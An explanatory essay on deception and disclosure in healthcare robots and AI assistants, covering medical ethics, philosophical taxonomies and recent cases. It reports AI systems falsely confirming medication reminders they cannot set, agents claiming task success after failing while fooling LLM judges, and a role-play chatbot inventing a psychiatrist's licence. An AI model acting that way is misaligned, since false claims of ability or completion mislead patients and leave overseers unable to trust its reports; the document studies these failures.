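# Honesty, Disclosure and Acceptable Deception in Healthcare Robots and AI Assistants

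## Honesty in medicine and the kinds of deception by machines

Healthcare robots and AI assistants talk to patients, guide their exercises, keep them company or write down what patients tell a doctor. All of them raise questions about whether patients know what the machine is, what it can do and what it records, and whether anyone may use it to mislead patients for their own good. These questions bring together two older debates, one among doctors and philosophers over how much to tell the sick, and one among writers on robot ethics over machines that look or sound more alive than they are.

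The debate covers social robots, health chatbots, rehabilitation machines and AI scribes. Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey (2021), computer scientists at the University of Sheffield, define a social robot in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* as a physical robot that can interact socially with people. Examples are the humanoid robots Pepper and Nao and the furry robot seal Paro. Most social robots could once manage only limited exchanges. Ranisch and Haltaufderheide (2024) describe how research groups and companies have since made open-ended conversation possible by connecting them to large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text to produce language. LLMs also run most current health chatbots, which answer medical questions or offer counselling on a screen. Rehabilitation machines guide or resist a patient's movements after a stroke or injury and report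 on performance. AI scribes record a medical visit and draft the clinical note.

### Lies, misleading truths and silence

The philosopher Sissela Bok defined a lie as "any intentionally deceptive message which is stated". The speaker thinks the statement is false but wants the hearer to believe it. Deception is broader, and means causing someone to hold a false belief, whether through words, design or silence. The philosopher Thomas Carson pointed out that deception also implies success. A doctor who lies to reassure a patient has not deceived them if they don't believe the lie.

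A doctor who sees a tumour on a scan and tells the patient that the scan is clear is lying. A surgeon misleads without lying if a patient asks how often the surgeon's own operations go wrong and the surgeon replies, truthfully, that the hospital has an excellent record, which leaves the patient with a false belief. A doctor who recommends an operation without mentioning that physiotherapy works about as well is withholding information. Concealing takes an active step, as when a nurse crushes a tablet that the patient has refused into a spoonful of jam. Withholding and concealing don't require words, so an engineer can build either into a device by omitting a notice or a recording light.

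### From protective silence to informed consent

For most of its history, Western medicine favoured withholding information from patients, on the grounds that bad news might demoralise them and slow their recovery. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018), a paper on cooperation between people and AI systems, quotes old advice to physicians to work calmly, "concealing most things from the patient". It also quotes the nineteenth-century American physician Oliver Wendell Holmes, who thought a patient had no more right to all of the doctor's knowledge than to all the medicine in the doctor's saddlebag.

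Practice then reversed within a generation. When Donald Oken surveyed American doctors in 1961, about 90 percent preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. Dennis Novack and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to hospital doctors in the late 1970s, and 97 percent preferred to tell them. Treatment had improved by then, so patients had more to decide after a diagnosis. The courts had also moved toward disclosure. A California appeals court used the phrase "informed consent" in 1957, and in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972) a federal appeals court held that doctors must disclose the risks a reasonable patient would find significant.

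Informed consent is voluntary agreement by a patient who has the capacity to decide, has received and understood the information that would matter to the decision, and is free to refuse. The law allows a narrow and contested exception, called therapeutic privilege, for information that would itself do serious harm. Deception undermines consent directly. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* asks "what is the patient consenting to?" if the doctor will not reveal the whole truth.

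Robots make the requirement harder to meet. *What helps, what hinders?* reports a focus group on using a service robot in group therapy for people with dementia. The group concluded that patients and their legal proxies had to give new consent for patient information to be used with the robot, even though the care institution already held much of it, and that patients must stay free to refuse at any time. Signed consent does not remove the difficulty, which *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) attributes to a gap between how much autonomy a robot takes from its user and how much the user feels they still have. Someone who overestimates a robot's abilities trusts it too much and makes bad decisions as a result. Even when a consent form states a robot's limits correctly, its face and voice can still suggest that it is more capable.

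### Danaher's three kinds of robotic deception

In *Robot Betrayal*, the philosopher John Danaher defines deception by robots in terms that later writers on social robots have adopted. He says a robot deceives when it uses a signal, such as a sentence, a glance or a facial expression, in a way that violates the expectations people normally attach to it, and the violation serves some further end. The signal is usually false or misleading, and the end may belong to the robot or to a third party such as its maker. Danaher therefore wants people to ask whose motives any robot's signals serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which a woman falls in love with one man through letters that another man wrote.

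He then sorts deceptions by what the signal is about:

- External state deception concerns the world outside the robot. Danaher's example is a diagnostic robot that gives a patient a false picture of their health in order to draw them into unnecessary treatment.
- Superficial state deception suggests an ability or feeling that the robot lacks. A robot with painted eyes may seem to watch over a patient and see nothing.
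- Hidden state deception obscures an ability or activity that the robot has. In an example from Margot Kaminski and colleagues, a robot turns its eyes away from a person while a concealed camera goes on recording.

Danaher considers external state deception a serious practical problem, but one that raises no new theoretical issue because the rules for human speakers should apply unchanged to machines. He mostly does not count superficial state deception as deception, since consistent outward behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of another's feelings. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes a stricter view, holding that a system that pretends to care is deceptive, and that this is problematic unless the benefit outweighs the pretence.

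Danaher considers hidden state deception the worst kind, and an example from care shows why. *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* suggests that a robot helping a patient to undress could turn its head away to protect the patient's privacy and dignity. The gesture is courteous if the robot has no other camera or switches it off. But if a camera elsewhere on its body keeps running, the gesture leads the patient to lower their guard when they most need it.

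Some cases don't fit neatly into the scheme because patients are wrong about who or what they are interacting with, which is partly a fact about the machine and partly a fact about the world. *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations*, a review of robotic coaches for older adults, notes that patients may believe a doctor is reading what they type to a chatbot, or may not know that a person is steering the robot. The dementia focus group also worried about remote steering and felt that hidden human control was deceptive. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* records the argument that patients have a right to know with whom they are interacting, and this argument covers all of these cases.

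### Betrayal and the duties of care

Danaher uses a theory of betrayal from the philosopher Avishai Margalit to explain why hidden state deception is worse. Margalit distinguishes thin relations, such as a purchase, which are governed by a contract and a few basic moral rules, from thick ones, such as family and friendship. Thick relations are held together by shared history, meaning and a sense of belonging, and the people in them owe each other loyalty. Betrayal gives the betrayed person good reason to reconsider what a thick relation meant, and it typically involves a third party. A companion robot that collects a lonely patient's confidences for an advertiser fits this pattern closely.

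Danaher argues that some relations between people and robots are thick enough for this to apply. He says companies that market robots as companions and carers should not escape the duties of those roles just because the product is a machine. He also rejects the defence that the robot was loyal to its manufacturer, since the patient is the one who shared experiences with it. He considers evidence that people judge robots more by results than they judge humans, which might suggest that they would forgive a robot's disloyalty in a good cause. He replies that the studies used dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, and that they describe the attitudes people have, which may not be the attitudes they should have.

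Henrik Skaug Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, disputes the ranking itself. He argues that both kinds of deception can betray, because feigning a quality hides its absence. A robot that fakes empathy conceals that it has none, and a robot that holds its chin and pauses before answering conceals that it could have answered at once. The logical point seems right, since almost any false signal about oneself also hides something. But deceptions still differ greatly in how much they can harm the patient. A theatrical pause does little harm. A hidden camera sends images of the patient to someone else, and feigned sympathy can do comparable damage if it coaxes out secrets that a company then sells. Danaher's label is a good guide to which deceptions are usually dangerous, but his Cyrano question is a better test of whether a particular one is.

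Care relationships also require a higher standard of honesty, and this doesn't depend on any theory of robot friendship. Sætra points out that deception betrays people only when they expect the truth, so a trader who names an inflated first price betrays nobody in the many markets where buyers expect it. Patients, however, do expect the truth. They are often ill or frightened, they depend on the people treating them, and they can rarely check what those people tell them. Guidance from Santa Clara University on care robots adds that older adults face more healthcare decisions, and more critical ones, than younger adults, and that many are more fragile.

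The law addresses such dependence through fiduciary duties, which require a lawyer or trustee, for example, to show special loyalty to the person whose affairs they handle. Danaher mentions these duties as another route to protection but finds them limited, because they cover only a narrow range of professional dealings. This objection is weaker in healthcare, where clinicians already owe patients professional duties that still apply when a hospital puts a machine at the bedside. Relying on fiduciary duties also avoids the weakest step in the argument from betrayal, the claim that a machine can be party to a thick relation. Margalit himself suggests at one point that only humans can.

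### Deception without intention

There is a more basic dispute about whether a machine can deceive at all. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper say that deception requires "the intentional creation of false beliefs". They argue that Paro, a robot seal, deceives nobody, since it can comfort people without anyone intending them to think it is alive. They consider deception in robotics wrong when the deceiver wants to manipulate someone for the deceiver's own ends.

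Sharkey and Sharkey approach deception from the perspective of the person who ends up with the false belief. Bok had already accepted that a speaker who is misinformed, tired or confused can deceive a hearer without lying. The edible viceroy butterfly is a plainer case, since it has the markings of the monarch, which birds avoid, without any intent to deceive. In care homes, some people with dementia have mistaken ordinary toy dolls for real babies, tried to feed them and given up their own beds for them, though no toymaker intended this. By the same reasoning, if a robot's appearance and behaviour lead a patient to believe that it understands or loves them, the patient has been deceived, whatever its designers intended.

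A drawback of this account is that it makes deception depend on the audience, so the same robot may deceive one patient on a ward but not another. It also brings the meaning of "deception" close to that of "mistake". Its advantage is that hospital staff can check for deception by asking patients what they believe about a machine, whereas a company can always deny that it intended to deceive. The account does not condemn every illusion. The Sharkeys consider a deception wrong when it harms individuals or society, and they expect two main sorts of harm. People may become attached to a machine that cannot return the attachment, and lose human company as a result. They may also overestimate what a robot understands and hand it decisions that it cannot make.

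There is little evidence on how often such harm occurs. In *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020) had older adults in two retirement villages meet a Pepper robot, acting as a learning companion, in eight sessions over four weeks. They analysed data from 14 people, of whom ten met the robot both with and without emotional displays and four met it only without. The displays made no apparent difference to how people accepted the robot, perceived it or became attached to it. This is mildly reassuring, but the sample was tiny, the researchers deliberately kept the deception weak, and the participants were cognitively healthy, so the result is weak evidence of how a robot would affect a patient with dementia who spends every day with it.

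Someone is responsible for a machine's deception even if nobody intended it. The Sharkeys argue that the robot cannot be responsible, because it can do only what people have programmed or trained it to do. They hold developers, programmers and sellers partly responsible for harmful deceptions that those people should have foreseen, such as the marketing of a toy robot, Cozmo, as having "real emotions". Sætra compares a robot to a costume that its designer wears at a masquerade, and extends responsibility to the owner who deploys it. In his view, a machine's unpredictability is no excuse, because someone chose to build it that way. Some clinicians already feel this responsibility. In *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology*, an interview study, one doctor worried that using robots at all was somehow deceiving people.

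As a remedy, the Sharkeys propose that manufacturers, like drug companies, should have to show that a robot causes no psychological harm and infringes no human rights. They would prohibit its use in care until convincing evidence showed a benefit.

### Matthias's four conditions

Andreas Matthias's *Robot Lies in Health Care* (2015) is the most direct attempt to say when a healthcare robot may deceive. Matthias begins with users who know little about robotics and form a mistaken picture of what a machine can do. He derives four criteria for permissible deception from an analysis of trust, autonomy and how deception erodes trust, and argues that deception meeting them is sometimes the right thing to do. As Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023) summarise them in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots*, a robot's lies should always be in the patient's best interests, increase the patient's autonomy,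 lead to no harm, and be transparent.

The patient's interest comes first because patients trust carers to act for them, and a deception that serves anyone else turns that trust against them. Cox and colleagues describe how human carers may seat a resident in a chair too deep and low to get out of alone, so that the resident does not wander. They note that a well-resourced home could avoid some such methods. A deception that mainly makes up for a shortage of staff serves the institution, so it does not put the patient's interest first.

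Deception threatens autonomy because a person with false beliefs cannot fully direct their own life. According to Cox and colleagues, Matthias's condition is that the deception must increase the patient's autonomy, not just respect it. A machine's pretended enthusiasm could meet this condition if it helped a patient who wanted to walk again to do so, but not if it steered the patient towards a treatment they would otherwise have turned down.

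Deception must be harmless as well as serve the patient's interest, because even well-meant deception can go wrong. A patient who believes that a robot understands symptoms may rely on it in an emergency. Deception may also harm other people. Sætra fears that patients who discover that machines have misled them will come to trust people less too, but he offers this as a hypothesis for research, without data.

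Transparency protects trust over time. If patients learn that a machine secretly deceives them whenever someone judges it useful, they have reason to doubt everything else it tells them, including the warnings they most need to believe.

Later proposals are looser. *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* would accept "minimally-necessary deception", which it justifies by weighing better health and wellbeing against possible harms. This standard is easier to apply at a bedside, but it could permit a good deal of deception if the benefit were large enough. Matthias's conditions, by contrast, must all be met. They are general, however, and Cox and colleagues observe that a carer or a programmer cannot tell from them which particular strategies are acceptable in dementia care.

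### How a deception can be transparent

Matthias's last condition looks like a contradiction, since a patient who knows about a deception should no longer fall for it. The contradiction is real when the deception is a false statement about the world. For example, a robot cannot deceive a patient by saying that a visitor is on the way and adding that this is untrue.

In *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, Babel, Saunderson and Rismani sort designs into four levels. At level 0, a system makes no claim to human features. Level 1, "transparent deception", combines a humanlike face or manner with a plain reminder such as "I am just a robot". At level 2, a system calls itself "I" and hints at intentions without correcting the user, and at level 3 it claims to have feelings or a self. They want level 1 to be the standard for most applications. Level 1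 designs can still affect users, because people who know that a robot is a machine still react to it as if it were alive. Sætra calls this partial deception. It is doubtful whether "deception" is the right word, since a person with no false belief is like someone at a magic show who enjoys a trick while knowing it is one.

Another option is to ask patients for consent in advance. People who join a blinded drug trial agree that they may receive a placebo, without being told at the time whether they have. Similarly, a patient starting therapy could agree that a machine may withhold discouraging results. The patient would know about the policy, though not each time the machine applies it, and could still refuse it.

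Both solutions work only if the patient can understand and remember what they are told. Someone with advanced dementia may forget the reminder within minutes. Being open with relatives or a legal proxy then guards against abuse, but the patient remains unaware of the deception. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that constant reminders would prevent attachment even in other users, and suspect that they would spoil the comfort some patients get from a robot pet.

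British guidance recommends something weaker than constant reminders. In 2010 two UK research councils, for engineering and for the humanities, brought together a group that drafted five rules for people who design, sell and use robots. The group published the rules online in 2011, and *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) reprinted them. They are not law, though a British Standard on robot ethics incorporates them. Under the fourth rule, robots "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users" and their machine nature should be transparent. A version for general readers bars the use of illusory emotions and intentions to exploit such users. The drafters had in mind, for instance, a manufacturer who tells the owner of a much-loved robot toy that it has needs, then charges to meet them.

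The rule permits some illusion: according to its commentary, a robot may give an impression of real intelligence, and this is sometimes desirable, provided that anyone who owns or deals with the robot can find out what it really is. The drafters call this being able to "lift the curtain" and suggest providing a bar code or a public register for this purpose. They also admit that this rule was the hardest to word. In healthcare, the problem is the word "exploit". A nurse who uses a robot to mislead a confused patient into eating lunch is not exploiting anyone, so the ban on exploitation does not apply. The transparency requirement does apply, but a register is of little use to a patient who does not know there is anything to look up.

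## A care robot that promised medication reminders it could not give

People in a care home mostly learn what a robot can do by asking it. In *Rapid Integration of LLMs in Healthcare Raises Ethical Concerns* (2024), University of Potsdam medical ethicists Ranisch and Haltaufderheide describe testing a commercial care robot. The robot agreed to remind users to take their medication and confirmed that it had set the reminder, although it had no reminder function. Ranisch and Haltaufderheide knew of no earlier documented case of such a risk in an LLM-driven robot already on the healthcare market.

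### The test on a Pepper robot

In August 2024, they began by asking ChatGPT itself, in free and paid versions, to remind them to take their pills. Every model they tried declined in English, but in German the models agreed and asked for a time. Occasional checks in French, Spanish and Mandarin produced similar false offers.

Ranisch and Haltaufderheide then tested an off-the-shelf elder-care app on Pepper, a humanoid robot about 1.2 metres tall with a tablet on its chest. The app offered fitness exercises, games and a conversation mode, which turned speech into text, sent the text to ChatGPT and spoke the reply. Its developer advertised that the robots would "relieve nursing staff in their everyday work". The researchers expected the robot to refuse a request for medication reminders, because the app usually declined medical questions.

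Four testers spoke German to the robot in three kinds of conversation. In some runs, they asked a direct question in one of five wordings, then requested a reminder in two hours. In others, they followed a flow chart, starting with a question such as "Who are you?" and following up on any relevant function the robot mentioned. In the third kind, free conversation, they played a care-home resident exploring what the robot could do. Crashes and speech-recognition failures cut 22 runs short.

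| Conversation | Runs | Completed | Robot confirmed it could set reminders | Robot confirmed a medication reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 170 | 154 | 154 | 154 |
| Flow chart | 30 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Free conversation | 40 | 36 | 31 | 28 |

The robot brought up medication unprompted in 26 of the flow-chart runs but in only three of the free conversations, probably because the flow chart included questions about what support the robot could give.

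In the 28 free conversations that ended with a confirmed reminder, the robot also agreed to remind the user to take ibuprofen together with torasemide, a diuretic, without warning that the two drugs interact. This is less damning than the false promise of a reminder, since a doctor may have approved the combination and an alarm clock would give no warning either. But unlike an alarm clock, the robot presented itself as a supportive carer in every completed flow-chart run, and a user might take its silence for approval.

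The study covers one app in one language, with no patients. In the direct-question runs, the testers restarted the interface only when they changed the question's wording, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones. The 154 confirmations clearly show that this product had the fault, but for these reasons they are a poor estimate of how often it would occur elsewhere.

### How the false promise arises

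Pepper's hardware is too weak to run a large language model, as *Transforming dementia caregiver support with AI-powered social robotics* explains, so a robot of this kind usually calls one over the internet. The app sends the model the developer's written instructions, which give it a role, along with the conversation so far and the resident's request. The model then produces a plausible continuation. A helpful carer who hears "Can you remind me to take my medication?" would normally say yes, so the model is likely to generate the same answer.

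The robot's "yes" did not set a reminder, because the Pepper app had no scheduler, a program that stores a time and makes the robot speak when that time comes. The language model could not give the reminder on its own, since it runs only when software sends it a message, and no software would send one two hours later. The app also did not check the model's reply against the robot's actual functions before playing it aloud.

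Developers often don't give a model the information it would need to decline tasks the robot can't do. Ashok, Babel and colleagues (2026), in *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?*, examined ten studies of LLM-driven robots that described their prompts, the instructions given to the model. Nine defined the robot's identity, but none stated the limits of its body, sensors or software. These were research systems, and commercial prompts may be better, but the Pepper result gives little reason to assume so.

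### One missed dose

Suppose a resident with mild memory problems asks the robot at one o'clock to remind her about her heart tablet at three. The robot agrees. She believes she can stop thinking about the time, and leaves the tablet on the table. At half past one a nurse asks about it, and the resident says the robot will remind her. The nurse, who knows the home bought the robot to relieve staff, believes her and moves on. At three no reminder comes. The software has no record of one, so it registers no failure and alerts nobody. A colleague finds the tablet during the evening round.

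At one o'clock, a visible list of reminders would have exposed the error, because the list would have been empty. At half past one, the nurse could have caught it if she had known what the robot could do. Asking the robot would probably not have helped, because the model would have based its answer on text that included its earlier promise. At three, the only sign of the error was that no reminder came, and the person best placed to notice had asked for the reminder because she forgets things.

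A refusal would have been better for the resident, because she could then have asked the nurse or set a kitchen timer. Older voice assistants did refuse, which often annoyed their users. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues, 2026) looks back on years of placing such assistants in the homes of people with mild cognitive impairment. When one user asked for gift ideas for a 49th wedding anniversary, the assistant replied, "I don't know how to help with that".

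Their work also shows that a working reminder does not establish whether someone has taken a tablet. Seven pairs of patients and care partners received real medication reminders over 20 weeks, and users responded with questions such as "Are you sure I have not taken it". The assistant could not explain why it was asking or use what people told it about their pill organisers.

### Newer models and newer robots

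The models that Ranisch and Haltaufderheide tested are now old, but newer models have the same fault. In *Protective Capacity Hallucination*, Lee (2026) gave eight language models a role, such as assistant at a water park, without stating any limits. The models had no tools and could only write. Across 13,600 sessions, Lee described injuries and quarrels to them and counted the replies in which a model presented itself as able to act in the world, for example by promising to call the police. In sessions where one user reported an injury in a dispute over a poolside spot, Claude Sonnet 5 made such a claim 57 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 did so 95 percent of the time, and Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.5 did so every time. In sessions where one user reported violence by a partner, none of the eight models made such a claim.

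Lee suggests that a model infers its abilities from its role. Training pushes it to be helpful everywhere, but teaches it what to do when it can't act for only a few well-known dangers, such as partner violence, where it refers people to a crisis line. This could explain why the Pepper app declined medical questions but accepted reminders, which sound like a household request. Lee also expects assistants tuned to be more caring to make more false claims unless developers state the assistants' limits, but has not tested this. The percentages don't carry over to care homes because Lee used one wording for each situation, tested no robots, and counted even an offer to call staff as a false claim.

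A consumer product showed the same fault in 2026. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI acknowledges ChatGPT voice model cannot track time* (2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time a mile run and received an invented finishing time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "a known issue" and thought a fix might take another year. According to Fortune, OpenAI released a new voice mode in July that can complete tasks, so the timer fault may already be fixed.

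AI companies have begun to measure related failures. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the reports it publishes with its models, and that OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours of GPT-5.6.

*Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026) found that most systems add a language model for conversation but leave the robot's control software largely unchanged, the same arrangement that failed on Pepper. Few of the studies it reviewed systematically report failures or explain how staff should step in. Even so, in one geriatric day-care unit, successive improvements that included a language model raised a robot's usability score from 47.9 to 69.3 out of 100.

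Some newer designs link what the robot says to what it can do. *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (2026) counts a trial as a success only if the robot chooses the right action, calls the right function and physically carries out the action. The robot succeeded in 84 of 90 trials, compared with 44 for a keyword system. Zubatiy and colleagues are placing an LLM-based assistant called Robin in assisted-living apartments, where its twice-daily check-ins with residents can include reminders, but that study is at an early stage. None of these experiments repeats the medication test on a care robot with a current model, so they do not show how common the fault is in robots now on sale.

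### Keeping a robot's claims true

The easiest remedy is to list the robot's real functions in the model's instructions. Ashok and colleagues include such a list in a template for robot prompts, along with a protocol for failures. For Pepper, the list might state that the robot can lead exercises, play games and talk, but cannot set reminders and should send anyone who wants one to a nurse. Lee also recommends stating limits, although the study did not compare prompts with and without them.

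A model can still ignore the list, and the list goes out of date when a function breaks. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) reports that AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, often carry on when a tool they need is missing. In 91 of 100 such cases that the researchers checked by hand, the agent gave a final answer without calling any required tool. Some of those answers may have come from memory, since the tasks were public, but memory cannot replace the tool a robot needs to give a reminder.

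It is safer to have ordinary software confirm the reminder instead of the model. The developer adds a scheduler, and the model sends it a structured request containing a time and a drug name. The robot speaks a confirmation only after the scheduler reports that it has stored the entry. The confirmation is a fixed sentence that ordinary software fills in from the stored entry. This requires no new technology. *Assist-As-Needed* (2025) mentions Pearl, an earlier mobile robot that gave older adults timed medication reminders without a language model.

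The fixed sentence matters because models that have tools still misreport what the tools did. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared agents' closing messages with the database in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. When agents failed at a task, they still claimed success in 45 percent of airline cases and 47 percent of retail cases. The figure was 3 percent in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result. Advani warns that one such setting cannot prove that checking made the difference, but the result supports giving residents and nurses a list they can inspect. Amazon's *Managing Reminders and Tasks with Alexa+* describes such a list, which users can see in an app or ask to hear.

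Using another language model to monitor the conversations would be a poor substitute. Advani tested five models as judges, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Confident language at the end of a conversation misled them, much as it would mislead a resident.

Even an accurate report of success does not guarantee that the user got what they needed. *EmailBench* (2026) found that 99.7 percent of one model's 1,170 tool calls ran without an observed failure, but notes that this does not show whether they did what the user wanted. Alexa+ reminders ring by default on the device where the user set them, so a patient who has gone to lunch in another room may not hear them. Assistants can also report failure when they have succeeded. PhoneArena's *Why some Pixel and Android users are experiencing alarm/timer confusion* reports that Google's Gemini assistant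 sometimes says it failed to set an alarm that the clock app has in fact set, because the assistant stops waiting for confirmation too soon. If the alarm were a medication reminder, a nurse who believed that message might set a second one, and a forgetful patient might take a second dose.

Developers can also make refusal the default, so that the robot declines any request that matches no function. This would have prevented Pepper's promise, but it makes a robot less useful to people who speak indirectly. The keyword system in the elder-care trials failed every time someone hinted at a need, such as by saying "I'm thirsty". A robot can also refuse a request that it is able to carry out. Android Authority's *You might need to argue with Gemini to get it to work* (2026) describes a home assistant that said it could not play white noise, then played it when the user insisted. Patients who learn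 that insisting sometimes works may also argue when the robot really cannot do what they ask.

The pretest is a reason to test in every language in which a company sells the product, since a safety team working only in English would have seen ChatGPT decline the request and might have passed it. Test results also become outdated quickly. Within days of the first German results, Ranisch and Haltaufderheide could no longer reproduce the fault in the paid version, and a new memory feature later brought it back in some accounts, again only outside English. Small samples are also weak evidence, because 30 runs without the fault are still compatible with it occurring in about one conversation in ten. A developer would need to repeat much larger tests after every model update, and even these would not cover every way a user might phrase the request.

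### Deception or defect

Ranisch and Haltaufderheide call the robot's behaviour deceptive, using Danaher's category for machines that suggest an ability they lack. The label fits the Sharkeys' account of deception but not Sorell and Draper's, which requires intention. Nothing suggests that anyone at the company wanted residents to expect reminders the robot could not give.

The robot's statement "I will remind you" has the form of a promise. Lee draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin to argue that such words work only when the speaker has the standing to carry them out. A chatbot without a telephone, for example, can't promise to call the police. The robot's other statement, "I have set the reminder," is a simpler case because it reports an event that did not happen.

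Calling the fault a defect would avoid that dispute, but the word suggests a problem users can discover for themselves, such as a dead battery. A false confirmation hides the defect from the people who depend on the function. Besides repairing the software, someone therefore needs to tell residents who have been counting on reminders that none will come. The question of intention also changes once the developer knows about the fault. Ranisch and Haltaufderheide informed the developer of their results, and any company that kept selling such an app unchanged after such a warning would be knowingly leaving its users with a false belief.

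*Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (2025) argues that when an LLM-driven robot misbehaves, it is unclear whether to blame the robot's developer, the language model or the training data. For the Pepper app, it is fairly clear that the developer is mainly to blame. It knew which functions existed, put the model into a care product, advertised the product as help for nurses and could have tested it in German. OpenAI is less to blame because it could not know what every customer's robot could do, but it still bears some responsibility because ChatGPT made the same false offer with no robot involved.

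Care homes have a part in this too, since a member of staff could have exposed the fault by setting one reminder and waiting two hours. Staff may not think to do this because they associate the word "deception" with other things. In the interviews behind *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies*, participants raised concerns about deception only when discussing Pepper, particularly the idea of giving it a relative's voice. *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations* advises clear documentation and staff training, which would help if staff learned to trust the manual over what the robot says it can do.

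Regulation may not cover this case. Some writers want LLMs in healthcare to be approved as medical devices, but Ranisch and Haltaufderheide accept that such a requirement may not apply to a system limited to reminders. They add that people will ask other health questions of a robot that presents itself as a carer.

Some false claims of this kind may not be accidents. In one of Lee's scenarios, a cabin crew member spilled hot coffee on a passenger and asked the model for help. Grok 4.5 described giving physical care, such as applying a cold compress, in all 100 sessions. Lee suspects that the model's design favours immersive role-play. If a company chose that style for a care robot, a list of the robot's real functions would not correct it, and the company could no longer say the false claims were unintended.

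## A chatbot that said it was a licensed psychiatrist

Character.AI is a role-play website and app where people talk to invented characters run by a large language model. Users write the characters and publish them for others. On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board sued the company behind the site, Character Technologies, over a character called Emilie that had claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. The company says its characters are fictional and that it tells users so in notices on the site. The dispute raises a wider question about how much such a notice can do when the conversation contradicts it.

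### The conversation with Emilie

The Pennsylvania Department of State makes the following allegations in its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026). A state investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and found a large number of characters. He chose one called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The character mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if it could assess whether medication might help, it replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor."

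The character also claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years in practice and full registration with the British medical regulator. When asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania, it said yes, added that it had worked in Philadelphia for a time and gave a licence number, PS306189. According to the department, this is not a valid Pennsylvania medical licence number.

Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by 17 April 2026. One user can account for many interactions, so this figure is not a count of people. It also does not show how many users asked about a licence or believed the answer.

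The model probably produced the false claim of a licence because it suited the chatbot's role, as with the care robot's false reminder.

Other role-play sites have the same fault. In June 2026, *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI, Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors* (White, 2026) reported a test by the news organisation Spotlight PA. A reporter described symptoms to popular companion and role-playing chatbots and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi) gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. Under the same conditions, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed, so a language model can evidently discuss symptoms without inventing credentials.

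The test also gives the companies a partial excuse. Replika requires users to create their own character, and the reporter's character at first said that it could not give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It produced a licence number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor, and someone who has just done that is unlikely to believe the result. The excuse is weaker for Emilie, because the investigator found that character ready-made through an ordinary search.

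### The charge of unlicensed practice

Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act forbids treating patients without a licence. According to the law firm Cooley, it also forbids purporting to practise medicine, using a title that suggests authority to practise, and claiming such authority in any other way. Emilie's title, supposed training and licence number could each count as evidence. Under the Act, the state does not have to prove that the character treated anyone or that anyone was injured. Governor Josh Shapiro's administration is seeking a preliminary injunction to stop the company from presenting its characters as licensed professionals.

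It is less clear who made the false claim. A user presumably wrote that Emilie was a doctor of psychiatry, and the company's model made up the rest. The complaint accuses the company of practising medicine by "allowing" a character to talk to the public while claiming to be a licensed doctor. Newsday reported that the case could help settle whether chatbots fall under the federal law that generally shields internet companies from liability for what their users post. The case for that protection is much stronger for the character's description than for the licence number, which no user wrote.

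The company may also raise a free speech defense, as it did when a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued it over the death of her 14-year-old son. According to Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, the judge in that case wrote in May 2025 that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. The parties settled, and the case ended in October 2026 without a final ruling on either point.

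No ruling on Pennsylvania's complaint had been reported by early December 2026. The defendant announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October to sell itself under court supervision. Bankruptcy halts most lawsuits against a company, but American law lets governments continue actions that enforce their regulatory powers, so the filing does not necessarily end this one.

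The sale may matter more to users than the lawsuit does, because an order against Character Technologies alone might not bind the new owner. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a notice to the bankruptcy court in which a coalition of state attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, asked for conditions on any buyer. One was the removal of characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or attorneys. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the platform with a bid of over $32 million. The court scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the sale was expected to be completed around the end of the month. The announcement includes a promise that the buyer will maintain safety standards but does not mention characters that pose as doctors.

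### The defence that it is all fiction

*Pennsylvania sues Character.AI* (Levy, 2026) reports that the company declined to comment on the lawsuit but sent a statement about its disclaimers. The company uses them to tell users that its characters are not real people, that everything the characters say "should be treated as fiction", and that nobody should rely on the characters for professional advice.

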